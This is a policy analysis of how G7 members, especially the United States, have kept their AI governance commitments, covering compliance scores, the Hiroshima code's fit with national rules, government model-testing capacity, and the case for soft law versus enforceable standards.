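To turn a score into a percentage, the group adds 1 and multiplies by 50. For example, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave seven of the eight members +1 on a promise about AI at work and gave France 0. The average was 7 ÷ 8, or +0.88, which the report lists as 94 percent. Because 0 converts to 50 percent, a government can reach 50 percent with a single strong action.

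*2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) assessed 20 promises. None was specifically about AI, but the report counted AI measures under a promise about trust in digital technology. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) separately scored the leaders' instruction to set up the Hiroshima process. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored two AI promises.

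| Summit | Promise | US score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima process | +1 | +1.00 (100%) |
| 2023 | Increase trust in digital technology and counter authoritarian approaches | +1 | +0.88 (94%) |
| 2024 | Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunity at work | +1 | +0.88 (94%) |
| 2025 | Keep investing in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 0 | +0.75 (88%) |
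| 2025 | Use AI for secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | +1 | +0.75 (88%) |

Kirton, who directs the group, calculated that members' compliance with their AI promises had averaged 92 percent since 2018, compared with 78 percent for G7 promises on all subjects. Kirton concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the 92 percent is based on only four of 127 promises, and the 127 include some on quantum technology. Adding the 2024 and 2025 scores in the table brings the number of scored promises to seven, which is still very few, and lowers the average to 91 percent. In none of the seven did governments promise to test a model or reduce a particular danger.

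In Apulia the leaders made two promises closer to AI safety, to deepen coordination between their AI institutes and to develop a brand for organisations that report on the Hiroshima code. The group left both out of the 20 commitments it assessed, although they are easy to check. The brand now exists. On coordination, five months after the summit the United States hosted the meeting that founded the Network, but it then missed the next two joint testing exercises.

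Promises about risk have also become a smaller share of the total. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI promises at the 2018 Charlevoix summit dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the leaders' AI statement from Kananaskis, when Trump was again president.

### What a score leaves out

A member needed four strong actions to earn the full score of +1 on AI at work. Rudolph and MacKellar accepted many kinds of action, from funding research to teaching children about AI, and set no minimum size. Four training courses with few or no participants could therefore earn the same score as a programme that found jobs for many people.

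Their evidence for the United States has 32 entries, 28 of them from Biden's last seven months in office. Several have little to do with equal opportunity at work, such as an ambassador's visits to Paraguay and Chile, the government's testing agreements with two AI developers, and the Network's first joint test. The four entries from Trump's first months include the revocation of Biden's AI order and a memorandum that loosened the rules for AI in federal agencies.

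Under the group's rules, a country can score −1 for cancelling earlier measures. The analyst kept the United States at +1, judging that the repeals had not reversed policies on inclusion and noting that Trump had also signed an order on AI education. This is a defensible reading of a promise about jobs, but the +1 does not measure American AI policy in general and does not reflect the largest change in that policy during the period.

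Hazra and Bisagni also wrongly credit the United States with Biden's signing of the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductor manufacturing, which they date to January 2024. Biden signed it in August 2022, nine months before the Hiroshima summit.

The change of president had a greater effect on the American score across all 20 subjects. According to Rudolph and MacKellar, it fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent in May 2025, while no other member's score fell. For the 2025 summit it was 73 percent, with the lowest marks for promises on Russia, the Middle East and poor countries' debt. Who is president does not fully explain the score, which rose under Trump from 64 percent for the 2019 summit to 95 percent for the 2020 summit.

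### The Hiroshima code and national rules

If governments took the Hiroshima code seriously, their own rules should resemble it. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the code with AI rules in the G7. They explain in an earlier version, published by CSIS, that they identified the documents closest to the code for Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and judged how compatible these were with it.

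They sorted the code's eleven actions into three groups: six on risk management, two on openness towards the public and other organisations, and three on ethics and social aims. They found a high degree of interoperability, meaning that a company could follow both the code and the national rules without much conflict or duplicated work. The members agreed most clearly on broad values such as human rights, transparency and preventing bias, and all of them concentrated on high-risk AI.

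The governments differed mainly in the kind of rule they favored. The EU's AI Act and a bill then before Canada's parliament covered every industry, while Japan, the UK and the US preferred rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models.

This overlap is weak evidence that the code changed anything, because the G7 based it largely on policies members already had. The comparison also mixes voluntary guides with binding law. NIST's risk framework and the EU's AI Act can contain similar advice on testing, but an American company can ignore NIST's without paying a fine.

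National rules have changed considerably since the comparison:

- **United States.** Habuka and Socol de la Osa counted more than 105 draft AI bills by August 2024, over 35 of them about reducing risks. The federal government still has no compulsory safety standards for frontier models. Biden's order is gone, and California and New York have passed their own laws.
- **EU.** The AI Act remains in force, but an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
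- **Japan.** Parliament passed a general AI law in May 2025. It mainly promotes research and use, and it has no fines for developers.
- **Canada.** The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended parliament.

These changes did not break the Hiroshima code, because the code lets each government choose how to carry out the eleven actions.

### Public capacity to test frontier models

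No group seems to track commitments made at the AI summits as the Toronto group does for the G7. But at Bletchley Park and again in Seoul, governments promised to build up their own ability to test frontier models, and that promise is fairly easy to track.

Britain and the United States both started quickly, but Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, while the American institute's first budget was $10 million. In July 2024 a federal technology fund gave the energy and commerce departments another $13.8 million, only part of it for work on AI safety. That November the Commerce Department set up a taskforce on AI and national security with staff from across the government, which let the small American institute borrow specialists it could not afford to hire.

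| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: access to unreleased models | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| US: legal powers | Compulsory reports on very large training runs and their safety tests | Voluntary early access; export controls can bar foreign users |
| UK: access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a 17-day interruption at the White House's request |
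| UK: legal powers to demand a model | None | None |

In September 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required AI developers to report every quarter on their training plans, safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the executive order it was based on before the regulation took effect.

Wider access to models makes the American record better than the administration's speeches suggest. Britain spent more at the start and has kept its AI institute going under two governments, but its access to models is less secure.

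Both countries would probably score +1, meaning full compliance, on the Toronto scale for building capacity. But neither institute can block a release, so a company can still launch a model that failed the institute's tests even if the government has fully kept this promise.

### What the United States would have done anyway

A government may do what it promised for reasons unrelated to the promise. Hazra and Bisagni count the White House's July 2023 deal with AI companies, Biden's executive order on AI and the testing agreement with Britain as American compliance with the Hiroshima summit. But the deal and the order were domestic projects, and the G7 copied from the deal when it wrote its code of conduct. A G7 account of how members are carrying out the 2025 plan for AI in small firms has a similar problem, because it includes "existing and planned" investments, and a programme that existed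 before the summit cannot be a result of it.

The table gives a rough judgement of the main American actions, based on their timing and on whether the United States could have taken them alone.

| American action | Likely without the forums? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises to the White House, 2023 | Very likely | They came before the Hiroshima code |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Very likely | It rested on American law and applied at home |
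| Founding a testing institute, 2023 | Likely, perhaps later | Officials already had plans, but Bletchley Park gave them a deadline |
| Joint tests with Britain, 2024 | Possible | They needed only a bilateral agreement |
| Hosting the Network's first meeting, 2024 | Unlikely in that form | Leaders had agreed in Seoul that their institutes should cooperate |
| Trump's order on frontier models, 2026 | Very likely | It followed alarm in Washington over Anthropic's Mythos |

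The forums seem to have mattered most where the United States needed partners, and least in its decisions about its own companies. The Network needed partners, and so did American developers' reports on the Hiroshima code, since the questionnaire would not exist without the G7. These are real results, but smaller than a rule about when a company may release a model would be.

The change of US administration in January 2025 is a crude test of whether G7 commitments constrain national policy. The commitments stayed the same, but US AI policy changed within days of the inauguration. If the commitments had constrained that policy, more of it should have lasted. The parts that did last, above all testing for hacking and weapons risks, were ones the new administration wanted for its own reasons.

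### Soft law or enforceable standards

The first argument for soft law is that governments can agree on it faster than they can pass legislation. The G7 had a code less than six months after its leaders asked for work on generative AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU published the final law in July 2024, and some of its duties will not apply to companies until 2027 or 2028.

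Soft law is also easier to keep up to date. The G7 applied its code to "the most advanced AI systems" without strictly defining them, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this was because it wanted to adapt as the technology changes. A law has to define exactly whom it covers, and a computing-power threshold that fits this year's models may miss next year's, especially if developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power.

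The international texts' ability to survive changes of government is a more doubtful advantage. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code outlasted the Biden administration, while Biden's executive order on AI did not. But an act of Congress would have been much harder to undo than an executive order, and the international texts probably also survived because their provisions are so modest.

The case for enforceable standards is strongest where caution costs money. Suppose two developers promise to give outside experts six weeks to test every new model. One keeps the promise, while the other skips the tests and gets the first customers. Under a voluntary code, the careful company loses six weeks of sales and will be tempted to skip the tests next time. If a regulator can impose a fine larger than the profit from releasing first, both companies can afford to wait.

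Enforcement also has drawbacks. A legislature can write the wrong test into law, or set requirements that only the largest companies can afford. These are good reasons to keep detailed methods out of statutes, but weaker reasons to oppose a few basic duties, such as giving independent testers access, telling the truth about the results and reporting serious incidents.

Governments can also turn a voluntary text into law, so the choice between voluntary and binding rules is less stark than it often sounds. According to CSIS, a law can refer to the Hiroshima code, contain the same substance or formally incorporate it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa would add a shared vocabulary, more closely matched standards and specific ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. Redress would be the largest change, because it would give someone outside government a reason to check whether a company had kept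 its commitments.

The G7 cannot take that step because it has no legislature or court. For most frontier developers, the decision belongs to Congress and the American states, and so far only the states have acted.
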